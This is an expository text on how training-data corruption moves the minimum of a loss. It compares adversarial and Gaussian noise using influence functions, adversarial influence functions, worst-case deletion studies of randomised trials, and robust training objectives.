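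The shrinkage caused by a penalty is easier to accept when the loss is flat in only a few directions. For the line, a penalty with λ = 0.01 doubles the curvature for the slope, which halves both the slope and the farthest the adversary can move it. The intercept shrinks by only 1%.

### The pull of a single outlier

Hampel's influence function applies the first-order formula to a different change in the data. Let T(F) be the estimate for a distribution F, and mix in a small share ε of probability at the point x:

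IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)]/ε as ε falls to zero,

where δₓ puts all its probability at x. At the old minimum the gradient of F's own loss is zero, so the mixture's gradient there is εψ(x), where ψ is the gradient of the loss at the single point x. The first-order formula then gives IF(x) = −H⁻¹ψ(x), the form that appears in *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026).

Machine-learning researchers use the same expression to estimate how much a training example matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that deleting a point is equivalent to adding −1/n to its weight, so deletion moves the parameters by roughly H⁻¹ψ/n. For the measurement 5.9, the predicted shift in the mean is −0.09 and the true shift is −0.10.

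The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all x. For the mean, IF(x) = x − mean, which is unbounded, so the sensitivity is infinite. For the Huber estimator, which clips each point's pull at ±b, the sensitivity is b/β, where β is the share of points that are not clipped. On a standard normal distribution, this is about 1.46 for b = 1 and approaches the median's value of 1.25 as b shrinks. In the worst case, 1% outliers therefore move the median by about 0.0125.

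*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) calls the version computed from a sample a "local" form of worst-case stability. It measures the effect of the worst replacement of one point in that dataset, and another dataset may be more fragile.

### Small changes to every point

An adversary with a small-change budget does not need outliers. Lai and Bayraktar define the adversarial influence function, or AIF, for this case. With the budget (1/n) Σ |Δᵢ|ᵖ ≤ ηᵖ and W(η) as the worst-case displacement,

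AIF = lim W(η)/η as η falls to zero.

Their first theorem computes this limit for M-estimators with one parameter. Applying the first-order formula to one data point at a time gives the rate at which the estimate responds to that point,

cᵢ = −(∂ψ/∂z at zᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂ψ/∂θ at zⱼ),

and the total displacement is roughly Σ cᵢΔᵢ. The adversary makes this sum as large as the budget allows, and the best way of doing so depends on p:

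- For p = 1, it spends the whole total nη on the point with the largest |cᵢ|, and the AIF is n · max|cᵢ|.
- For p = 2, it changes each point in proportion to cᵢ, and the AIF is √(n Σ cᵢ²).
- When the only limit is that no point may move by more than η (p = ∞), it moves every point by η in whichever direction helps, and the AIF is Σ |cᵢ|.

For p between 1 and infinity, the general formula is n^(1/p) (Σ |cᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1). When p is below 1, the adversary's problem is no longer convex, and Lai and Bayraktar give no closed form.

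A location estimator shifts along with the data, so its cᵢ add up to 1 and Σ |cᵢ| is at least 1. The AIF for smaller p is at least as large as Σ |cᵢ|, so no location estimator can have an AIF below 1. The mean, with every cᵢ equal to 1/n, has an AIF of exactly 1 for every p, so a defender who wants the smallest AIF can use the mean without knowing which p the attacker faces.

The Huber estimator responds only to the points it does not clip, each at the rate 1/(βn). The theorem gives its AIF as β^(−1/p), which is √(1/β) for p = 2. A trimmed mean that keeps m of the n points has an AIF of (n/m)^(1/p), which equals the Huber value when m/n = β. The median is a trimmed mean that keeps only the middle point when n is odd, so its AIF is √n for p = 2 and n for p = 1. When n is even, it averages the middle two points, and its AIF is √(n/2) for p = 2 and n/2 for p = 1.

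All four estimates are 5.0 on the ten measurements, but they respond very differently to attacks. The Huber estimator in the table has b = 0.5, and the trimmed mean drops two values at each end, so both respond to six points.

| Estimator | AIF, p = 1 | AIF, p = 2 | AIF, p = ∞ | Largest shift from replacing one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| Huber | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.17 |
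| Trimmed mean | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Median | 5 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.15 |

Of the four, the mean is the most stable against tiny changes everywhere, but it is also the only one that a single outlier can move without limit. When each value may move by at most η, all four are equally stable. The mean's advantage appears when the budget lets the adversary concentrate its changes where they have the most effect.

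### An estimator between the mean and the median

The height of the influence function at x measures how much an outlier at x shifts the estimate, and its slope there measures how much the estimate responds when a point already at x moves a little. The gross-error sensitivity is the greatest height, and the AIF is a kind of average of the slopes (for p = 1, the maximum). The best possible AIF requires a slope of 1 everywhere, but then the height grows without limit, so the gross-error sensitivity is unbounded.

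Lai and Bayraktar therefore minimise the AIF for p = 2 while capping the gross-error sensitivity at ξ. They also require Fisher consistency and a pull that never decreases as x increases. When the data have a symmetric density f, the optimal influence function has slope

max(0, ν − ϑ/f(x)),

where the constants ν and ϑ make the average slope 1 and enforce the cap. (An asymmetric density needs a separate constant for each tail.) A stretch of positive slope uses up the same height wherever it lies, but it raises the average slope only where there are data. The best estimator therefore climbs fastest where the data are dense, more slowly as they thin out, and not at all in the tails.

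The Huber estimator instead has a constant slope up to its threshold and zero slope beyond. On a standard normal distribution, with the gross-error sensitivity capped at 1.84, the optimum's slope falls from 1.17 in the centre to zero at ±2. Its AIF is 1.042, slightly lower than the Huber estimator's 1.052 under the same cap.

Lai and Bayraktar estimate the starting point θ of an exponential distribution, whose long right tail makes the mean especially sensitive to outliers. With the cap ξ set to 3, the optimal slope is about 1.050 − 0.0087eˣ, where x is the distance above θ. The slope reaches zero at x = 4.8, and only about 0.8% of clean points lie further out. The AIF is about 1.008, so limiting the effect of outliers reduces stability against tiny changes by less than 1%. This cap is fairly loose, and the loss of stability grows as ξ falls.

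### What the vanishing budget hides

An AIF of √n can greatly overstate how far an adversary can move the median. With p = 2 and 1,000,001 points that follow a standard normal distribution, a budget of η = 0.01 can move the median by about 0.09. Multiplying that budget by the AIF, which is 1,000 here, gives 10.

To raise the median by t, the adversary has to lift every point between the old median and the new one up to the new one. If f is the density near the median, this involves a share ft of the data, and the average p-th power of the changes is ftᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1). Setting that equal to ηᵖ gives

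t = ((p + 1)ηᵖ/f)^(1/(p+1)).

With f = 0.4 and η = 0.01, the median moves by t = 0.09 for p = 2 and t = 0.22 for p = 1, regardless of n. The mean moves by 0.01 in both cases, so for p = 2 the median moves about nine times as far as the mean, rather than a thousand times as far.

The AIF gives the correct rate only until the middle point reaches its neighbour in the ranking, and neighbours get closer as n grows. For estimates built from sorted values, such as the median and the trimmed mean, Lai and Bayraktar derive the AIF under the condition that n^(1/p)η is at most half the smallest gap between distinct data points, so that the order cannot change. For the ten measurements with p = 1, that means η ≤ 0.005. The smallest gap in a random sample typically shrinks like 1/n², so as n grows, the condition soon holds only for negligible values of η.

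The condition is stricter than it needs to be. For p = 1, the median's rate of 5 holds up to η = 0.04 on the ten measurements, and the trimmed mean's rate of 1.67 holds up to 0.36. The trimmed mean keeps its rate over a larger range of η because six points have equal weight, so an adversary that has pushed one of them as far as is useful can then push another. For the same reason, the trimmed mean's rate remains informative for large n, unlike the median's.

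For any estimate that is a weighted sum of sorted values, the AIF times η is an upper bound on the displacement at every η. Matching the old and new values in sorted order never increases the total change, so the adversary gains nothing by reordering the data. The product of 10 for the median was therefore a valid but useless guarantee. Lai and Bayraktar note that the AIF describes only vanishingly small corruption, and they leave larger budgets to future work.

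### Several parameters at once

Bayraktar and Lai extend the theory to estimates with d parameters and measure displacement as the sum of the absolute changes in all of them. Their formula takes a maximum over all 2ᵈ patterns of plus and minus signs, which is about a million patterns for 20 parameters. With ordinary distance and p = 2, the answer is the largest singular value of the matrix of responses, so this search is unnecessary.

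For estimating a location and a spread together, the AIF is again provably at least 1. The mean paired with the standard deviation has an AIF of √2 when p = 2. An adversary can move either one by η, but the most effective changes to the data are different for each, so it has to split its budget between them.

In linear regression, an adversary who can alter inputs as well as outcomes has more ways to move the minimum. A point with input x, outcome y and residual r = y − xᵀθ contributes rx to the estimating equations. Changing the outcome by Δ changes that contribution by Δx. Changing the input by a small u changes it by approximately ru − (uᵀθ)x, so large residuals and large coefficients both help the adversary. If a coefficient is 10, raising its input by 0.1 changes the residual as much as lowering the outcome by 1.

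Outliers can also move the minimum through the product rx. Huber's version of robust regression clips r but not x, so a point with an extreme input can still have a very large effect. Two other proposals, by Mallows and by Merrill and Schweppe, also reduce the weight of points with unusual inputs. The AIF for these methods has extra terms because altering one input can change the weights of other points.

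### How far robust training moves the solution

In *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020) study where the minimum moves when the developer trains against an imagined adversary. In this adversarial training, every training input shifts, within a limit, in the direction that most increases its loss. They find that the minimiser moves at the rate −H⁻¹Φ, where Φ is the average change in the gradient that these shifts cause. They call this rate the "adversarial influence function" but note that it differs from the quantity in Bayraktar and Lai's work.

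Adversarial training and poisoning can affect the mean differently. If each value may shift by up to η, adversarial training minimises the average of (|θ − z| + η)²/2, which is the original loss plus η times the average absolute error and a constant. The absolute error term pulls the minimum from the mean towards the median. If the largest of the ten measurements were 15.9 instead of 5.9, the mean would be 6.0 and the median 5.0, and training with η = 0.1 would give 5.92. A poisoner with the same limit could move the ordinary mean as low as 5.9 or as high as 6.1.

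To check the formula, Deng and colleagues fitted a two-coefficient linear regression to 500 points. The gap between the predicted and measured rates narrowed as the shifts shrank. They did not test extremely small shifts because the algorithm only approximates the minimum, and dividing the leftover error by a tiny η gives a meaninglessly large number.

They also studied how much the move raises the loss on clean data. For a linear model that uses m of M equally informative features, this increase is roughly proportional to m((M − m)σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of each feature and τ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The increase grows until the model includes about half of the features and then shrinks, so a bigger model isn't necessarily more sensitive. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, had earlier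 bounded the same kind of increase using only the largest and smallest curvatures. Such bounds can be very loose. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, as for the line, the upper bound is a million times the lower.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021) let the adversary choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance η of the data. This distance is the smallest average movement (in the p-th power sense) that turns one distribution into another. For p = 2 and small η, they show that the worst-case loss is approximately L(θ) + ηR(θ), where R is the root mean square of the slope of the loss with respect to the data. Robust training therefore behaves like ordinary training with a penalty ηR, and its minimiser moves by about −ηH⁻¹∇R(θ*).

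In least squares with changes to the inputs only, this movement is

−η · s · H⁻¹θ*/‖θ*‖,

where s is the root mean square residual. When H is the same in every direction, the coefficients shrink towards zero in proportion, and otherwise the flat directions change most. If the adversary's limit applies to the largest change in any one input rather than to the length of the whole change, each coefficient's sign replaces its share of θ*/‖θ*‖. The result then approximates the square-root LASSO, a standard method for regression with many inputs. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and ten coefficients, the approximation closely matched the exact solution.

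Both rates describe a developer's response to an adversary who wants to raise the loss, rather than the worst-case displacement W. Both contain the factor H⁻¹, as the poisoning formulas do, so a flat direction makes the solution sensitive to the training method as well as to the data.

### When first-order formulas fail

The first-order formula fails most seriously when changing the data also changes the curvature of the loss. Suppose ten points each have input 0.2 and outcome 1, and the model predicts θ times the input. The minimiser is 5. Lowering every input by 0.1 moves it to 10, while the formula predicts 7.5. Lowering the inputs by 0.19 moves it to 100, while the formula predicts 9.75. Lowering them by 0.2 makes every input zero, so the loss is completely flat and any θ fits equally well. This flattening can't be detected from the first-order rate on the clean data.

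Removing points also lowers curvature, so influence estimates tend to be too small. In least squares, the exact effect of removing point i is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ is the point's leverage, which measures how much of the curvature it contributes. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with half as many parameters as points, the average leverage is 1/2 and a typical removal moves the fit about twice as far as estimated. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports the same underestimation for models with many parameters, and that a rescaled estimate tracks the true effects much more closely.

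The influence function can also be misleading when outliers make up more than a small share of the data. Replacing one, two, three or four of the ten measurements can move the median by as much as 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 respectively, and replacing five can move it any distance. Multiplying the shift from one replacement by the number of replacements gives only 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75 for three, four and five. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) plots displacement against the share of corrupted points for larger samples. The curves were nearly the same for samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, but they rose earlier and more sharply for data with very heavy tails. Among three losses tuned to be equally efficient on clean data, Huber's had the minimum that moved least.

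Adding a second-order term makes the linear approximation useful for larger radii. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives such terms for the worst value of a quantity that depends smoothly on a distribution. In a numerical example, the linear approximation was well off once the radius of the Wasserstein ball exceeded 0.25, while the second-order approximation remained close. The theorems assume that no probability is concentrated at single points, so they do not directly cover a finite dataset. The second-order term can still matter for the ten measurements. When η = 0.1, their worst-case squared error is 0.276 + 0.105 + 0.010 = 0.391, and the linear approximation omits the 0.010.

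The first-order term is sometimes zero or undefined. Sauldubois cites work by Fiechtner and Blanchet on regret, the excess of the loss over the best attainable. In that work, the first-order sensitivity is zero at the ordinary minimiser, so the second-order term determines the effect. The formula for adversarial training requires each point's loss to have a nonzero slope with respect to its input, because otherwise no direction of attack stands out. If H is not invertible, as happens when least squares has more parameters than points, −H⁻¹ġ does not exist.

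Training may also stop before it reaches a minimum. In that case, Deng, Dwork and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the stopping point and add enough curvature to make it bowl-shaped. The formula is valid for this approximation, but the result depends on how much curvature they add. Derivatives at one minimum also cannot predict a jump to another.

Checking a whole region avoids some of these problems. Suppose that, for every corruption within the budget, the corrupted loss has curvature of at least μ throughout a ball of radius R around θ*, and its gradient at θ* has length at most γ, with γ < μR. The corrupted loss then increases outward everywhere on the ball's surface, so it has a minimum inside the ball, at most γ/μ from θ*. For the ten points with input 0.2, lowering each input by 0.1 gives a curvature of 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.05 at θ = 5. The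 bound is 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is exactly how far the minimum moves.

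## Why is an adversary's noise not like Gaussian noise?

In the Gaussian noise model, errors in the data are independent random draws from a bell curve with mean zero, and they depend on neither the data nor the learner. Such errors mostly cancel, whereas an adversary can choose changes of the same size that add up. A bound on the worst-case displacement of the minimum also holds for random errors, but it is usually far larger than the displacement they cause.

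### The mean under random and aligned shifts

Suppose each of n data points is a list of d numbers and shifts by a distance η. The mean then moves by the average of the n shifts, which has length η if they all point the same way.

The squared length of the sum of n shifts is the sum of their squared lengths plus a cross term for every pair. If each shift has length η and its own random direction, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves nη². The sum therefore has a typical length of η√n, and the mean typically moves by η/√n. Aligned shifts move the mean by η, which is 100 times as far when n = 10,000.

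The gap is even wider if only one direction matters, for instance because a decision depends on a single coordinate of the mean. The random movement of η/√n spreads over all d directions, so its component along any one of them is about η/√(nd). The adversary can move the mean by the full η in that one direction, which is about 1,000 times as far when n = 10,000 and d = 100.

Aligning the shifts takes no knowledge of the data. A thermometer that reads 0.1 degrees too high does it by accident, so the Gaussian model can fail without any adversary. Even slight alignment matters. If each point is a single number and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error has a root mean square of

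η√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.1η, ten times the value for independent errors. Collecting more data does not bring it below 0.1η.

### Two ways to measure a matrix

The same comparison works for any estimate that responds smoothly to the data. If the vector Δ contains all nd changes, the minimum moves by AΔ to first order, where the matrix A has a row for each parameter and a column for each number in the data. We assume that the changes have a root mean square length of η per point under both kinds of noise, so Δ has a length of about η√n.

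The adversary picks the Δ that A stretches most. The largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector is its operator norm, ‖A‖, so the adversary moves the minimum by

η√n · ‖A‖.

For a single parameter, this is η times the adversarial influence function that Lai and Bayraktar derive for p = 2.

Gaussian noise gives each of the nd numbers an independent error with variance η²/d. Every entry of A adds its own square, times that variance, to the expected squared displacement. The root mean square displacement is therefore

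η‖A‖_F / √d,

where the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

For the mean, A consists of n copies of the d × d identity matrix side by side, each divided by n. A stretches a vector most when its n shifts are identical. If each shift has length one, the whole vector has length √n and the mean moves by one, so ‖A‖ = 1/√n. A has nd nonzero entries, each equal to 1/n, so ‖A‖_F = √(d/n). The two formulas then give η and η/√n, as before.

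In general, an adversary moves the minimum √(nd/r) times as far as Gaussian noise does, where r = ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² is the stable rank of A. The stable rank lies between 1 and the number of parameters, and roughly counts the directions in which the minimum moves easily. It is d for the mean and 1 for a single coefficient.

A flat direction in the loss lowers r, which widens the gap between the effects of an adversary and Gaussian noise. In the earlier example, a line is fitted to points at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. If only the outcomes change, then d = 1. The slope responds ten times as strongly as the intercept, so r = (100 + 1)/100 = 1.01. With n = 10,000 and changes of 0.1, the adversary moves the minimum by 1, while Gaussian noise moves it by about 0.01.

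Random displacement is also predictable. *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2013) considers independent errors with mean zero, equal variances and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It proves that the length of AΔ stays close to its Frobenius value, with deviations of order η‖A‖/√d, and that the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with the square of its size. The adversary's displacement is √(nd) times η‖A‖/√d. Errors of +η or −η, decided by independent coin flips, cancel as well as Gaussian errors do.

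The linear formula does not apply to the median, but the gap between the effects of adversarial and Gaussian noise is similar. In the earlier example with 1,000,001 points, an adversary could move the median by 0.09, while Gaussian noise of the same size typically moves it by about 0.00014, less than 1/600 as far.

An adversary with partial control falls between random noise and an adversary with full control. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked this out for the inputs to trained classifiers. If the boundary between classes is not too curved, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the output. If the attacker can choose freely within a random m-dimensional subspace of the inputs, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is only 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions. The same geometry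 applies to training data, so an adversary limited to a random 1% of the nd directions can still move a single coefficient about a tenth as far as one who controls them all.

### Dropping points at random and on purpose

An adversary who can only delete records has no shifts to align but can still choose which records to delete. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) study how far an estimate can move when someone drops a fraction α of the data. They were thinking of economics, where surveyors miss some households and the people affected by a policy differ from those in the sample. The calculation is the same for malicious deletion.

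Each point has an influence score ψᵢ, the first-order effect of raising its weight, so deleting the point changes the estimate by about −ψᵢ. To raise the estimate as far as possible, an adversary deletes the αn points with the lowest scores. Broderick and colleagues split the resulting change into two factors:

change ≈ σ · T.

The noise, σ, is the root mean square of the nψᵢ. The shape, T, is minus the sum of the deleted points' scores, divided by σ. For the mean, nψᵢ is zᵢ minus the mean, so σ is the standard deviation of the zᵢ.

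The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from one random sample to another, equals σ/√n, so it shrinks to zero as n grows. T instead approaches a nonzero constant, because the values nψᵢ settle into a fixed distribution and T depends on that distribution's lower tail. In a regression with one input x and error e, for example, the distribution is that of xe divided by the average of x². Its lowest 1% has a negative average, and deleting those points moves the estimate by about the same amount whatever n is. Measured in standard errors, the worst deletion moves the estimate by T√n, which grows without limit as n increases.

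T is at most √(α(1 − α)). The standardised scores nψᵢ/σ have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. If the scores in the deleted fraction α average −m, the remaining scores must average αm/(1 − α) to keep the overall mean at 0. The mean square is then at least αm²/(1 − α), so m is at most √((1 − α)/α). The bound on T follows because T = αm.

For α = 1%, that limit is 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues calculate that T is 0.0266 for normal data and 0.0022 for the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. T can be low for the Cauchy distribution because outliers make an estimate more fragile by raising σ rather than T.

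The lowest 1% of standard normal values average −2.67. Deleting them raises the mean of the rest by 2.67 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.027. This shift is 2.7 standard errors when n = 10,000 and 27 standard errors when n = 1,000,000. The table compares the shift with the effects of other disturbances to the same data.

| Source of error in the mean | Typical size, n = 10,000 | Typical size, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
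| Random sampling (standard error) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Gaussian errors of size 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Aligned shifts of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random 1% dropped | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Lowest 1% dropped | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Once n exceeds about 5,400, dropping the lowest 1% of normal data moves the mean by more than 1.96 standard errors. Broderick and colleagues conclude that if a study finds no significant effect and its sample is large enough, then for any fixed α there is always a fraction α of the data whose removal makes the effect significant. But a significant effect can survive the worst deletion if it is large compared with σ.

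### One household in 16,500

Broderick and colleagues applied their method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. The largest trial covered about 16,500 households in Mexico. Greater access to loans changed household business profits by an estimated −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88.

One household had an influence score of −4.95 on this estimate, in the sign convention used above. When Broderick and colleagues removed it and refitted the model, the estimate rose to 0.40, with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, changed a result indistinguishable from zero into a significant benefit of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

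The change of sign is less striking because the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero. The single household was also an extreme outlier that accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. The significant reversal after 15 deletions is harder to dismiss, because if the final standard error is interpreted in the usual way, such a result would be unlikely to occur by chance.

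Results that looked secure could be fragile too. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide who could sign up for Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Researchers estimated that coverage raised the share of people whose health was not poor by 9.9 percentage points, which is 5.5 standard errors from zero. Removing 155 of about 23,500 people from the data reversed the sign of the estimate. For one measure of the number of healthy days, removing ten people made the effect insignificant.

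Some findings were much more robust. In a study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico, 6.6% of the data from the last period studied had to be removed to reverse the estimated effect on those households' consumption. The estimated effect on their better-off neighbours was no longer statistically significant after only three observations were removed. The original researchers had already trimmed outliers by removing the highest consumption figures from the neighbours' data, but this had not solved the problem.

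These figures come from refitted models, so the worst case for the same number of deletions is at least as bad. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) confirmed by exact search that one deletion flips the sign in two of the seven microcredit trials and that 15 are enough in each.

In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) found similar fragility in a comparison of gene activity in healthy and diseased cells. Removing less than 1% of the cells could change the result for thousands of genes, and removing a single cell could do so for hundreds. Standard errors did not reveal this fragility because, as Shiffman and colleagues explain, they rest on the assumption that the sample represents the target population without bias.

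### Bias that more data cannot remove

Independent errors make an estimate vary more between samples, but this variation shrinks as the sample size grows. An adversary can introduce a bias that does not shrink. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and an adversary adds 0.1 to each. An analyst unaware of this computes a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true mean in 95% of samples. With 100 measurements, the bias equals one standard error and the interval contains the true mean 83% of the time. With 400 measurements, this falls to 48%. With 10,000, the bias is ten standard errors and the interval almost never contains the true mean, because the additional data have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

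However, random noise can also bias an estimate that depends nonlinearly on the data. Suppose the outcome always equals the input and the inputs have a root mean square of 1, so that a line fitted through the origin has a slope of 1. Gaussian errors of size 0.1 in the inputs reduce the fitted slope to about 1/(1 + 0.1²) = 0.990 in a large sample, and more data does not remove this bias. An adversary with the same budget can shrink every input by 10% and raise the slope to 1.111. The adversary's effect is about 11 times as large, and this ratio stops growing with √n once n is large. The random bias is proportional to η² and the adversarial displacement to η, so for changes of size 0.01 the ratio is about 100.

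The adversary's best changes depend on which model someone plans to fit, while Gaussian errors do not. The earlier attack on three middle values moved the median by 0.4 but the mean by only 0.1. An attacker who guesses the wrong model can waste most of the budget.

Not seeing the data can weaken the attacker even more. Lai and Bayraktar cite a linear regression method that finds the correct coefficients, given enough data, even when an adversary has corrupted most of the outcomes. The method relies on the adversary choosing the changes without looking at the data. Against an adversary who does look, no location estimate that shifts with the data has a breakdown point above one half.

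### Why random tests miss the worst case

A developer might test stability by adding random noise to the training data, retraining the model and recording how far the parameters move. Repeating this many times shows the effect of typical noise but gives almost no information about the worst case. For the mean of 10,000 numbers, the adversary's displacement is 100 times the standard deviation of the random displacement. Random noise would produce even a tenth of the adversary's displacement less than once in 10²² trials.

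The adversary's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the dataset. A set of 10,000 small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers, gives the adversary about 31 million numbers to change. As long as the linear approximation holds, random noise typically moves a single coefficient about 1/5,500 as much as the adversary could.

Random deletion is also unlikely to find the worst subset, because there are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 households from the Mexican trial. Trying every small subset would take too long. In one example, *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) estimates that it would take about 10⁴⁸ years.

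Stronger random noise is a poor substitute for an adversary. For the mean, multiplying the noise by √n makes the typical random displacement as large as the worst case. But with n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the noise would then have a size of 10, ten times the data's standard deviation of 1. If the model responds nonlinearly, its response to such large noise doesn't show how it responds to small changes.

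Testing a trained model with random noise can miss perturbations that an adversary would find. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For about 90% of the test images, they found a small perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the adversarial one changed the answer for 0.17% of these images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times.

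Sutton and colleagues also prove that, for a point near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The result requires some margin between the data and the boundary. In another of their examples, where the typical distance to the boundary approaches zero as the dimension grows, random noise causes errors at a steady rate. Their tests changed the inputs to a trained network, so each trial takes little compute, while a trial on training data usually requires retraining the model.

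### When the Gaussian model is the right one

Many errors are independent. The central limit theorem implies that a measurement error approximately follows a bell curve if it is the sum of many small, unrelated disturbances. The theorem of Rudelson and Vershynin extends the same cancellation to many errors that don't follow a bell curve. A laboratory that averages 10,000 readings with independent errors of 0.1 reduces the error to about 0.001. If it planned for aligned errors instead, it would have to allow for an error of 0.1, the same as for a single reading.

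Worst-case analysis can also flag ordinary data. Broderick and colleagues show that a correctly specified model without outliers can fail their deletion test only because the effect is small compared with σ. They advise treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it.

Even in a clean random sample, some subset has to be the most influential. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) works out how large that subset's influence tends to be in linear regression, then tests whether the observed influence is too large to be natural variation.

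In Adult Income, a dataset of 32,561 people, removing the most influential 1% could raise the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021. Neither change was excessive by a test of whether such influence could arise naturally. In a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, removing six shrank the estimated effect of crime on house prices from −0.108 to −0.035 and made it statistically insignificant. By the same test, the probability of that much influence arising naturally was 0.001.

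The test helps find anomalies but offers little protection against an adversary who deletes data. Removing 325 people from the Adult Income dataset can move the coefficient just as far whether or not the change is statistically surprising.

Some accidental errors fit neither model well, because nobody intends them but they don't cancel against other errors. Konrad and Kuschnig examined measurements of 1,295 sparrows in which head size and leg length appeared unrelated, with a slope of 0.011. Without one bird, the slope was 0.219 and highly significant. They suggest that someone may have entered that bird's two measurements in the wrong columns.

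To justify the Gaussian model, a developer needs evidence about how the errors arose, most directly from checking a random sample of records against a trusted source. The errors should average zero and be unrelated to the inputs, the outcomes and one another. The developer can also check independence by grouping the errors by source or date. Averages over groups of 100 independent errors should have about a tenth of the spread of individual errors, so a wider spread suggests a shared cause.

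A random sample can easily miss rare corruption. If someone had falsified the records of the 15 influential households in Mexico, a random check of 1,000 households would have missed all 15 about 39% of the time. A clean record is also weak evidence that an adversary won't act later.

Worst-case analysis makes most sense when people with a stake in the result can add, alter or withhold records, as they can when a developer collects training data from the open web. The number of records they could reach then helps to set the adversary's budget. The same analysis may be needlessly cautious when the data come from a closed set of instruments with well-tested errors.

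A dataset can contain both kinds of noise, with independent errors in most records and an adversary controlling the rest. If the adversary can delete 1% of normally distributed data, it can shift the mean by more than the standard error once there are more than about 1,400 points. Collecting more data beyond that reduces the standard error but not the shift the adversary can cause.

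## Do the two kinds of noise call for different training objectives?

Least squares follows directly from the Gaussian noise model. Suppose each outcome equals the correct prediction plus an independent Gaussian error of variance σ². An error of size r then has a probability density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). Multiplying the densities of all n errors and taking the logarithm gives

log-probability of the data = constant − (1/2σ²) Σ rᵢ².

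The parameters that make the data most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) therefore minimise squared error. If the density fell off as exp(−|r|/σ), they would instead minimise absolute error, and so lead to the median.

Squared loss penalizes one error of 10σ as much as 100 errors of σ. This suits Gaussian errors, which almost never reach 10σ, but an adversary can create errors that large. Take 10,000 Gaussian measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The mean, which minimizes squared loss, has a standard error of 0.010, and the median has one of 0.0125, so squared loss is somewhat more precise on clean data. But an adversary who replaces 1% of the points can move the mean by any amount, and the median by at most about 0.025. Squared loss has no disadvantage only when the adversary's budget restricts it to small changes.

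Huber's loss is a compromise originally justified for symmetric outliers, not for an adversary who pushes in one direction. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that Huber minimised the worst-case variance of the estimate in large samples under this assumption. Symmetric outliers pull the estimate equally in both directions, so they make it noisier without shifting it. One-sided outliers do shift it, but Huber's loss limits the shift by capping each point's pull.

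### Averaging over noisy inputs

Suppose a linear model predicts xᵀθ and L(θ) is its average squared error. Add to each input xᵢ an independent noise vector uᵢ, with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate. The residual rᵢ becomes rᵢ − uᵢᵀθ, and its square is

rᵢ² − 2rᵢuᵢᵀθ + (uᵢᵀθ)².

The middle term averages to zero over the noise, and the last averages to σ²‖θ‖². Over n points, the noise adds nσ²‖θ‖² to the total squared error, or σ²‖θ‖² to the mean squared error. Minimising the result is ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of θ. The derivation uses only the mean, variance and independence of the noise, so the noise does not have to be Gaussian.

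*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extends this to neural networks. Small input noise adds σ² times the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its inputs. For a linear model that slope is θ, which gives ridge regression again. Expanding the loss in the noise also gives a second-derivative term, but Bishop shows that, to order σ², it vanishes at the minimum if the network is flexible enough to output the average outcome for each input.

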